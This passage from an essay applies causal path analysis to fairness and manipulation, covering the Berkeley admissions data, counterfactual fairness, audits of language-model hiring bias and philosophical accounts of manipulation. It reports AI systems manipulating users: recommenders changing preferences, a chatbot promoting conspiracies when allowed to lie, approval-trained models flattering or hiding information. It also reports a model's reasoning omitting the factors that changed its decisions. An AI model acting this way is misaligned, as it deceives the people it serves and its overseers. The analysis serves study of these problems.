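If a diagram has no path of the required kind, no system that fits the diagram has the incentive. If there is a path, the theorems guarantee only that *some* system that fits the diagram has it. For control incentives, the proof constructs a system in which each variable on the path copies the one before. Decision 1 then gives a utility of 1, but the utility falls to 0 if the variable in question is given the value it would have had under decision 0. A real recommender could have the same diagram but no control incentive, for example if polarised and moderate users clicked equally often on everything.

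Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) write in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* that, from a graph, "incentives can only be excluded, not confirmed". They tested how often a possible incentive is real, using a related one, the incentive to make the gap between two groups larger in the predictions than in the training data. They generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met their graphical criterion. When the predictor was scored only on whether it was right or wrong, the gap grew by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models. In another 1,000 models, which met a stricter criterion and used a scoring rule that rewards predicting the expected outcome, it grew that much in 16%. Random models may not resemble real ones, but a path in the diagram is weak evidence that a particular system has the incentive.

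A behaviour may still occur after the incentive for it has been ruled out. Without a response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores the variable, but another may respond to it, and a trained model may be far from optimal. The analysis also depends on the diagram being correct. Carey and colleagues note that removing an incentive on one variable may achieve little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Hammond and colleagues note that existing incentive results cover only one agent making one decision.

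### An incentive test for particular paths

A response incentive counts influence along every path, but a university might think that some paths from race to its decision are fair. Carey and colleagues in 2020, and Everitt and colleagues in 2021, left a path-specific version of the test to future work. Ashurst and colleagues supplied most of it in 2022. They measure how much larger an attribute's effect is on the prediction than on the true outcome, counting only effects along chosen paths. They prove that it is possible under a given graph for every optimal predictor to enlarge the effect exactly when one of the chosen paths reaches the prediction through a useful input.

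If all the chosen paths end at the prediction, there is no effect on the true outcome to subtract, so the theorem becomes a test for any path-specific effect on the prediction. This is nearly the missing test, but it covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict outcomes from examples, and it concerns average effects, which can be zero even when a path helps some applicants and harms others. For most choices of paths, it is an open question whether a stricter test exists for the scoring rule that rewards expected outcomes.

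Some later work deals with paths without testing for incentives in this way. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) measure how much of the disparity along each path comes from the data and how much comes from turning a probability into a yes-or-no decision. In their example, a company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. The most accurate yes-or-no rule based on gender hires every man and no women, so a gap of 2 percentage points becomes 100. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) sets separate conditions for allowed and disallowed paths, but these conditions constrain the predictor and don't test what its objective rewards.

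Ashurst and colleagues also show why labelling paths as fair or unfair can go wrong. Suppose human reviewers score degrees in maths and statistics at 5 each, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and women 80% of the statisticians. A model that imitates the reviewers but is given only the degree will score mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. It scores statisticians lower only because most of them are women. Blocking the direct path from gender has therefore moved the reviewers' bias onto the path gender → degree → prediction, which we might have allowed because using a relevant degree seems fair.

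The recommender's click model can fail in a similar way if it was trained on data from users whom earlier posts had already polarised. In both cases the designers have blocked the forbidden path in the system's diagram, but its influence returns through the training data of a model that lies on the allowed path.

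## Discrimination: paths from a protected attribute to a decision

The simplest causal rule against discrimination forbids the direct arrow from the protected attribute to the decision. Pearl's direct effect measures the influence along that arrow and is close to what courts ask about. In 1996 a US appeals court wrote that employment discrimination cases turn on whether the employer would have treated an otherwise identical employee of another race in the same way. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, translate this into a nested counterfactual. If an employer turned down a woman, we ask what the employer would have decided about a man with the qualifications she has as a woman.

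Comparing hiring rates can't answer that question. Nabi and Shpitser imagine an employer in a state that forbids discrimination over past convictions. The employer holds convictions against men and women alike, but it also prefers men. Half the applicants are men, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have convictions. The employer hires 5.95% of applicants with convictions and 5.15% of those without, so it seems to ignore convictions, but only because nearly all the applicants with convictions are men. If convictions were distributed randomly among applicants, the employer would hire 3.5% of those with one and 12.5% of those without.

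### The Berkeley admissions case

The opposite can also happen, with a large gap in rates but little or no direct influence against the group that does worse. In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. But applicants apply to departments, and some departments are much harder to get into than others. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest:

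| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |
| **Total** | 45% of 2,691 | 30% of 1,835 |

Women did better than men in four of the six departments. But about half the men applied to A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, and only 7% of the women did. So there are two paths to consider:

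- sex → department → admission
- sex → admission

Freedman and colleagues separate them by giving both sexes the same mix of departments, namely that of all applicants together. The admission rate is then 39% for men and 43% for women. We can also use the table to estimate Pearl's nested counterfactuals, by combining the admission rates of one sex with the departments chosen by the other:

| | Men's choice of departments | Women's choice of departments |
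|---|---|---|
| **Men's admission rates** | 44.5% | 30.3% |
| **Women's admission rates** | 51.5% | 30.3% |

With men as the reference group, the total effect of being a woman is 30.3 − 44.5, or about −14 percentage points. The direct effect is 51.5 − 44.5 = +7 points, and the effect through the choice of department is −14 points. Who has a complaint depends on which paths are forbidden, even though the graph and the data stay the same. If only the direct path is forbidden, men may have a complaint. If the department path is unfair too, the total effect matters, and women have a complaint about a 14-point disadvantage.

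The direct effect also depends on the choice of reference group. With women as the reference, it is close to zero, because women's largest advantage was in department A, where few of them applied. All these estimates also assume that the men and women who applied to a department were equally well qualified. If the 108 women who applied to A were unusually strong candidates, some of their 20-point advantage came from their qualifications rather than from how the department treated women.

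Chiappa and Gillam say that the department path was fair. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who published the original study in 1975, thought that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole and that the gap probably came from screening earlier in people's education. Someone could accept this and still call the path unfair, arguing that the university was passing on an injustice that began at school. Treating men and women alike within each department would then not be enough, and Berkeley would have had to admit women to the crowded departments at higher rates than men or create more places there.

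### Forbidding every path, or only some

*Counterfactual Fairness* proposed a rule that forbids both Berkeley paths. Take a person with protected attribute a₀ and other observed features x. Write D(a₁) for the decision about this person if the attribute had been a₁ and everything it influences had changed accordingly. The decision is fair if, for every possible decision d and every other value a₁:

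P(D(a₁) = d | x, a₀) = P(D(a₀) = d | x, a₀)

The simplest way to satisfy this is to use only variables that the attribute does not influence, but often nobody has measured them. *Counterfactual Fairness* gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, although they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will therefore overcharge members of this group.

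Suppose a driver's liking for red cars is X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of a racial group and 0 for everyone else. An insurer that knows only X cannot tell a calm member of the group from a more aggressive outsider. An insurer that also knows A can calculate U = X − A and set the price by aggressiveness alone. The insurer therefore has to use race in its calculation to keep race from affecting the price.

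This rule is too strict for anyone who thinks the department path at Berkeley was fair. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) gives two ways to relax it by labelling variables. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. On what the paper calls the skeptic viewpoint, every path from the attribute to the decision is a problem unless it contains a resolving variable. If department is a resolving variable, the department path at Berkeley is allowed, but the direct arrow is not.

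A proxy is a variable, such as a person's name, that is correlated with the attribute and that we think should not affect the decision. The benevolent viewpoint allows every path except those that pass through a proxy. It differs from the skeptic viewpoint on variables that nobody has labelled as legitimate or illegitimate influences. If a university has no opinion on whether high school is a legitimate influence, the skeptic viewpoint forbids the path race → high school → decision, and the benevolent viewpoint allows it.

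Hiding a proxy from a model may not remove the proxy's influence. Suppose each unit of the proxy P raises another input X by 2 units, and the model's score is X plus some multiple of P. If P is hidden, the score is just X, which still depends on P. Given access to P, the model can subtract 2P and cancel that influence, much as the insurer did with race.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no criterion based only on the statistical relations between the attribute, the features, the outcome and the prediction can always detect a path that lacks a resolving variable. This is because two causal graphs can produce the same data even when only one of them contains such a path.

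Nabi and Shpitser label whole paths, instead of variables, as acceptable or unacceptable. They argue that the label depends on the job: a path from gender through a fitness test to a hiring decision may be fine for construction work but not for accounting. Labelling paths also makes it possible to allow a variable's influence along one path and forbid it along another, as the college in an earlier example wanted to do with educational opportunity.

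Call the set of disallowed paths π, and write D_π(a₁) for the decision if the attribute carried the value a₁ along those paths and a₀ along all the others. Code a favourable decision as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0. Nabi and Shpitser require that

ε₁ ≤ E[D_π(a₁)] − E[D(a₀)] ≤ ε₂

where E is the average over the population and the two limits say how much discrimination we will tolerate. In the case they consider most relevant in practice, the limits are set to remove the effect entirely. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) uses the same difference to define an unfair effect. This rule permits influence along any path outside π, which counterfactual fairness forbids. Because it concerns averages, it also permits a policy that helps a hundred people and harms a hundred others along the same disallowed path.

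Chiappa and Gillam return to individuals with a rule they call path-specific counterfactual fairness:

P(D_π(a₁) = d | x, a₀) = P(D(a₀) = d | x, a₀)

This rule differs from counterfactual fairness only in the π, which permits influence along fair paths. It is stricter about individuals than Nabi and Shpitser's rule, because harm to one person and a benefit to another no longer cancel out. But Chiappa and Gillam's method lets the decision use information that Nabi and Shpitser's method discards. Suppose biased interviewers mark every woman down by 2 points, and two women score 9 and 5. Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over the interview score, so it ignores the difference between the two women. Chiappa and Gillam's method adds back the 2 points and uses 11 and 7.

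In medicine, one might want to permit some paths from sex to a diagnosis, because some diseases are much more common in one sex. A diagnosis that did not depend on sex at all would be a bad one. *SPARC* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the path-specific rule to chest X-rays, allowing sex to influence the prediction through the disease but not through other features of the image.

### Applications that differ only in a name

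The Berkeley figures are observational, so differences in qualifications could explain some of them. Experiments avoid this problem. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under typically white or typically Black names. The résumés with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. It also cites a later experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

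In these experiments the name is a proxy that the researcher can change, so the difference in callbacks measures the influence of perceived race on the decision, but not influence that runs through schools or neighbourhoods. A name may also suggest social class, in which case the gap in callbacks reflects both.

Researchers now run the same experiment on language models, and the results have been less consistent. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés from IT workers, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, these instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

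Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. With a description of Meta's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. They suspected that the description's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps remained when they removed that language.

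Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gaps in one setting, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to select the top 10%. The explanations did not help reveal the bias. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision about the same résumé when the race or gender changed, its reasoning mentioned neither.

Removing names from résumés doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. They compared Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and of broadly similar standing. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) surveys earlier audits and reports that models have made racist decisions on the basis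 of dialect alone, and that the prose of a résumé can reveal demographic identity even without a name.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the influence inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction that tracks race. When the model read a résumé, they moved the numbers along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups. They did the same for gender.

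Across the open models tested, this brought the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two others.

The correction reduced the college bias too, although Karvonen and Marks had found the race direction using names and not colleges. This suggests that both cues reach the decision through the same mediator:

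- name → model's representation of race → decision
- college → model's representation of race → decision

If the influence is blocked at this mediator, the model's representation of race, a college can still affect the decision in other ways, such as through what the model has learned about its courses. This fits the benevolent viewpoint, with the representation as the proxy. It would not satisfy counterfactual fairness, because race can still affect a person's opportunities, and so the experience on their résumé.

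### Which way do the models lean?

Gao and colleagues ran a larger audit of 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings, and the candidates in each pair were identical except for their names. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose white-sounding names 2.12 points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of those nine results are not significant after correction for the number of models tested.

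Many more decisions changed with the name than these averages show. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs (5.8%), preferring the white-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. Nabi and Shpitser's average counts only the difference between these two numbers, but a rule about individuals covers all 1,396 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B treated the candidates differently in 15% of pairs, though its net gap was only 3 points. Some of these changes may be reactions to a particular name rather than the race it suggests, so they may not all be evidence of racial discrimination.

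The most recent of these audits, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants one at a time, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In the rankings, being listed first mattered at least as much as any demographic difference the audit measured.

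When asked an open question about the purpose of a plain audit request, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison in some rankings by also varying the quality of the applications. The models then gave that explanation only 2% of the time, and still showed no detectable racial preference.

This doesn't refute Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models with short, plain prompts. In the earlier experiments, the gaps appeared only after the researchers added details about the company or the selection. Running those realistic prompts on the newer models would be more informative. The audits so far show that a name can influence a model's decision, but the size and even the direction of the influence depend on the model and the prompt. A rule against this path forbids influence in either direction,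 and Gao and colleagues agree that a screener that favours either group is unfair.

### What the rules cost the decision-maker

Nilforoshan and colleagues asked what happens when a decision-maker adopts such rules. Their hypothetical college has 100,000 applicants and room for a fixed share of them. On average, members of one racial group have had fewer educational opportunities and so have lower test scores. Everyone on the admissions committee wants more graduates. Some members also want more students from the disadvantaged group, to varying degrees, and none want fewer.

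For such a committee, every efficient policy sets a cut-off for each racial group and admits the applicants above it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is inefficient, because there is another policy that admits no more students and that every member of the committee prefers. In their simulation, the alternatives produced both more graduates and a more diverse class, so requiring path-specific fairness can hurt the group it was meant to protect.

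"Almost every" means that exceptions exist but depend on a coincidence. Once the college has fixed its capacity and the cut-off for one group, it has little freedom in setting the other cut-offs, and the fairness rule imposes more conditions than the remaining freedom can satisfy. The theorem also assumes that the committee members agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. The value of admitting an applicant must also vary smoothly across the population, so that no large groups of applicants are tied.

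Suppose the committee sees only race and test score and forbids the path that reflects coaching, as in the earlier example. A second theorem implies that if the path-specific rule must hold for every combination of race and score, the college must admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. Counterfactual fairness leads to the same result in this example.

Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission have a 90% chance. The rule requires that their chance stay the same, on average, if their race changes along the forbidden path. With a different race, they might have had any of the possible test scores. The chances attached to those scores must average 90%, and none can be higher than 90%, so all of them are exactly 90%. Every applicant of the other race therefore has a 90% chance. The same argument in the other direction shows that everyone in the first group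 does too. The college can't admit 90% of its applicants, so it has to lower the figure for everyone until the number admitted fits the class.

The argument depends on a change of race being able to lead to any test score. If it always shifted scores by the same amount, say 50 points, the committee would know what each applicant would have scored had their race been different, and could use cut-offs 50 points apart. The insurer recovered aggressiveness from a preference for red cars in the same way. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such a uniform shift would be rare in practice, because race probably affects different people's scores differently.

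Giving the committee information that race does not influence would also avoid a pure lottery, but this would not be helpful. If the committee knew each applicant's age, for example, the rule would let it select by age but still not by test score.

Defenders of path-specific fairness can adopt a weaker requirement. The rule leads to the lottery only if it must hold separately for every combination of features the committee sees. Nabi and Shpitser's version constrains averages over larger groups, so the second theorem does not apply to it, though the first usually does.

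Defenders of the rule could also reject the standard of comparison. Nilforoshan and colleagues judge policies by numbers of graduates and by diversity. Someone who thinks it is wrong to let race influence a decision along a certain path may accept fewer graduates to avoid that wrong, just as we accept that fair trials let some guilty people go free. The efficient policies also generally set different cut-offs for different racial groups, which many people would call discrimination. I think this reply successfully defends the rule as a moral constraint, but anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that the rule makes the disadvantaged group better off.

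### Business necessity

A decision-maker can also argue that a path should never have been forbidden. In US discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages one group by showing that the business needs it. In a causal model, accepting this defence means permitting the path through that practice. Kilbertus and colleagues' resolving variables also permit paths. A university that calls department a resolving variable is in effect claiming that it has to admit students by department.

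Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish two strengths of necessity. Under weak necessity, a path may carry a disparity that already exists in the true outcomes into the decisions, but the decisions may not enlarge it, whereas strong necessity allows them to. If the path in the hiring example were necessary, weak necessity would permit only the original gap of 2 percentage points, while strong necessity would permit the enlarged gap of 100. We therefore have to specify how much influence a permitted path may carry, as well as which paths are permitted.

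The committee already permits the path through academic preparation as necessary, but it still ends up with a lottery because the test score mixes preparation with coaching and the committee cannot separate them. It could avoid the lottery by declaring every path through the test score necessary and forbidding only the arrow from race to the decision. The college could then admit the highest scorers, as long as applicants with the same score had the same chance of admission. But it would have to let the advantage from coaching count in full, and it could no longer set a lower cut-off for the group with fewer opportunities.

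## Manipulation: paths through a person's beliefs and preferences

Almost anything we say to someone can change what they believe or want. If we forbade every path through a person's beliefs and preferences, we would ban teaching, medical advice and honest argument along with manipulation. To forbid only manipulation, we have to say which influences count as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about that.

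The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do X when she plans to do Y. He has already tried giving her reasons. He might now charm her, exaggerate the benefits of X, make her feel guilty about Y, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or threaten to sulk. People call all of these tactics manipulation, at least in some circumstances. A good account of manipulation would explain what they have in common while excluding rational persuasion and coercion.

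### Accounts that are already about routes

Some philosophers define manipulation in a way that translates easily into a causal graph. On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. If subliminal advertising worked as well as people imagine, it would be a clear example:

- hidden message → urge → purchase
- open argument → reasoning → purchase

This account forbids paths to the purchase that bypass Tonya's reasoning. But very little manipulation would break this rule, because none of Irving's tactics bypasses her reasoning altogether. When he makes her feel guilty, she still thinks about what to do and considers her guilt in deciding.

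A more influential version concerns awareness. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Alan Strudler comes even closer to the language of paths. He thinks someone manipulates another person whenever they change that person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain".

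An experiment can test for this kind of influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), each participant discussed with a chatbot one of 60 British policy issues on which chatbots had been persuasive in an earlier study. Telling people that the chatbot was there to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. The statistical method pulls the estimates for different issues towards each other, so these are not 60 independent results. Even so, part of the chatbot's influence seems to have depended on people not knowing its purpose. By Strudler's test, that part was manipulation, even if every argument the chatbot gave was sound.

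### Guilt trips, nagging and good reasons

Guilt trips and nagging are a problem for both accounts because they usually happen in the open. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing. Radim Belohrad suggests that manipulators hide their intentions, even if they don't hide the influence. This fits Iago, who wants Othello to take him for a friend, but it doesn't fit the teenager, whose intention is also obvious.

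Other accounts focus less on the route and more on the result or the method. On trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Robert Noggle defended such an account in 1996. It explains why a guilt trip is manipulative, since the victim feels more guilt than is appropriate, but it doesn't explain why nagging is manipulative, since nagging need not mislead anyone.

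According to pressure accounts, a manipulator makes refusing unpleasant without going as far as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced by the case for the drug but takes it to keep the relationship friendly. Pressure accounts explain nagging but not trickery, and most people who write about manipulative pressure say only that *some* manipulation works through pressure.

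In a more recent account, from 2025, Noggle argues that manipulation, whether by trickery or pressure, works by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty belief or emotion, and under pressure it is giving in against one's better judgement, as when the parent buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. But it is doubtful that all manipulative pressure involves a mistake, since the parent might reasonably decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

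On Michael Klenk's view, manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator doesn't care whether the method shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A recommender rewarded for clicks closely resembles such a manipulator, because its reward doesn't depend on whether a post gives the user good reason to believe it.

Moti Gorin similarly describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and adds that it need not bypass or subvert the victim's rationality. So someone could manipulate you by giving you true and good reasons. Suppose a salesman truthfully tells you that a car is safe and cheap to run. These are good reasons to buy it, but he gives them only because they sell cars, and he would have said the same about a dangerous car that was expensive to run.

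Nothing is wrong with the path from his words to your decision:

- true claims → your reasoning → purchase

The fault is on his side, because the facts about the car should affect what he says but don't. If Gorin is right, manipulation can consist in a *missing* causal path upstream of the manipulator's decision. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that manipulation is influence along a forbidden path.

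A defender of the path account could deny that the salesman manipulated you. You bought a good car for good reasons, so perhaps he is a manipulative person who didn't need to manipulate you this time. This reply is plausible for a single sale. It is less reassuring if you have to rely on him repeatedly, because he will be honest only as long as honesty helps him sell cars.

### Routes inside a person's reasoning

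A diagram with a single node for a person's preferences is too coarse to express most of these distinctions. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The wording could affect them in two ways:

- wording → estimate of the risk → choice
- wording → feeling of safety → choice

Both wordings give the same number. If patients understand it equally well either way, the difference in their choices must come through the feeling. A surgeon who picks a wording to steer patients is suspect because the steering relies on the path through the feeling. We couldn't say this with one node labelled "preferences", because both paths would run through it.

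The surgeon has to use some wording, so nobody could obey a strict ban on the second path. Some defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to help people choose better, conclude that choosing the wording deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to riding a subway car so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. A passenger who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. A lenient ban gives the right answer in both cases, because it allows the unavoidable effect but forbids using it as a means.

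But we can't simply forbid paths that run through feelings. Graphic warnings about smoking may work through fear, and applying the Golden Rule involves imagining how you would feel in someone else's place, but neither is obviously manipulative. Even guilt is sometimes appropriate. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her when he makes her feel guilty about it. The path remark → guilt → choice is the same whether her plan is immoral or harmless. We could split the guilt node into deserved and undeserved guilt, but telling them apart would require a moral judgement about her plan, which we can't get from the graph.

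The same difficulty arises with beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It substantially changed people's beliefs in both directions. Participants rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory.

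In both conditions the influence ran from arguments to beliefs, so a ban on that path would have stopped the debunking as well. When Costello and colleagues told the model to give only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. That instruction limits what the model can say but leaves the path from arguments to beliefs open. A truthful speaker can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention, so the instruction isn't a complete remedy.

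### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Researchers who study AI systems also have to deal with manipulation that no designer intended. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four axes along which definitions of it vary:

- incentives: whether the system would get more reward in training by changing people
- intent: whether the system's behaviour results from something like planning how to affect its objective
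- covertness: how unaware people are of the way the system is trying to change them
- harm: whether people end up worse off

Only incentives correspond to a forbidden path. Carroll, Chan and colleagues analyse them using the control incentives described earlier, which require a path from the system's action through the person to the reward. But they argue that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. It isn't sufficient, because a system with too little data or training may never learn to exploit it.

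Their main reason for thinking it isn't necessary is that a system could manipulate someone by chance. A more realistic example is a language model that picks up manipulative ways of talking from internet text because people on the internet use them. Its training rewards it for matching the text, and no path leads from its words through a reader's mind to that reward. If the model later manipulates someone, its words do affect that person's mind, but nobody could have predicted this from a diagram of its training objective.

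Intent depends on how the system arrives at its behaviour. Suppose two recommenders show the same polarising posts, one because of a quirk in its training data and the other because it has learned that polarised users click more. One way to tell them apart would be to change how posts affect users and see whether the recommender adapts to keep its influence. We would expect only the second to adapt. This test is an intervention, but it examines the system's reasons for acting, which the path from posts to opinions doesn't show.

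Covertness depends on what the person knows. We could add a node for the person's awareness, but awareness would be hard to measure. Asking people whether a system tried to change their minds may prompt them to say yes, and even the system's designers may not understand its strategies.

If we judge harm by comparing people with how they were at the start, we treat every change as harm, even when a news recommender has left them better informed. Comparing them with how they would have changed without the system avoids this, but we have to estimate something that never happened. Influence can also be arguably manipulative without being harmful. Changing the default on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, partly through people's inertia, and many would call that beneficial.

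We might try to represent all four axes with a more detailed graph, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt that a person's preferences and beliefs can be cleanly separated into different nodes. Without that separation, we can't forbid influence through preferences while allowing it through beliefs.

### When influence changes the judge

When people are asked whether they mind how a system has influenced them, the influence may have changed the standard by which they answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts over time. This model consists of states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function.

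Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers whatever affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the value a person in θ would assign to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. Any action can be evaluated using the reward function of any θ, including one the person isn't in when the action happens.

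In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them today, Bob is a conspiracy theorist tomorrow. If it does nothing, he is back to normal. The two Bobs evaluate the system's choices like this:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Original Bob** | −100 | 10 |
| **Converted Bob** | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts out normal and the system runs for three days. The total depends on who does the judging:

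| Judge | Show them every day | Do nothing every day |
|---|---|---|
| **Original Bob** | −300 | 30 |
| **Converted Bob** | 300 | −300 |
| **Bob as he is on each day** | 100 | 30 |

In the last row, Bob hates the first day of conspiracy theories but loves the second and third, so the first column is −100 + 100 + 100. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this kind of case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best according to every version of the person. A system will convert Bob if it maximises his total satisfaction over the three days, with each day judged by the preferences he has that day. Recommenders trained on long-run engagement have roughly this objective, since users click according to the preferences they have at the time.

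Making the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people and creates others. A system that plans over only two days would leave Bob alone, because converting him yields a total of 0 and doing nothing yields 20. But clickbait gets more engagement today and leaves users disillusioned later, so a system that ignores the future has more reason to use it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts. Besides the example of Bob and clickbait, they use one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. The table shows what they think a system would do under seven of the objectives, assuming that Bob starts out normal.

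| Whose judgement counts | Bob | Poet | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | bad | good | good |
| The person at the end | bad | bad | good |
| The person at the start | good | bad | bad |
| The person they would have become without the system | good | bad | bad |
| The person now, ignoring the future | good | bad | bad |
| The person at each moment, but the system must not change how their preferences develop | good | good | good |
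| Every possible version of the person, each of whom must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | good | good | good |

The eighth objective picks one version of the person as authoritative, so its results depend on which version the designers pick.

Using the person's initial judgement comes closest of these to blocking a path, because later changes in their preferences don't affect the reward. This protects Bob if he starts out normal, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one when the system learns his preferences. In the poet's case, the system changes Derek's preferences as a side effect of giving his earlier self what he wanted, and Derek ends up miserable. Removing the incentive to change someone's preferences therefore doesn't prevent the change or make it harmless.

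The last two objectives in the table do well in all three cases, but only by having the system do what would have happened anyway, such as showing ordinary news in the clickbait example. This would be a serious limitation for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. The final objective does allow a system to change someone if every version of the person agrees that the change is an improvement. This condition is reasonable, but people who have changed their minds about something important often disagree with their former selves about whether the change was an improvement.

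Diana's case is the most difficult for a path account. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she won't want it then. Her case has the same actions, transitions and payoffs as Bob's, but many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave Bob alone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues therefore conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine the right behaviour.

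On the strongest reading of the path claim, different verdicts should come from different paths. Bob and Diana are a problem for this reading because they have the same path in the model but get different verdicts. A defender could reply that the model leaves out the paths that matter. A more detailed graph would show that conspiracy theories change Bob through false beliefs, while exercise changes Diana through an accurate experience of how exercise feels. But we would still need to decide that false beliefs are a bad route and accurate experience is a good one. Some people would object to nudging Diana too, because they think a tired adult is entitled to be left alone.

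### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that training a language model on people's ratings resembles using the person's judgement at the end, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. A model can get better ratings by being more helpful, but also by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

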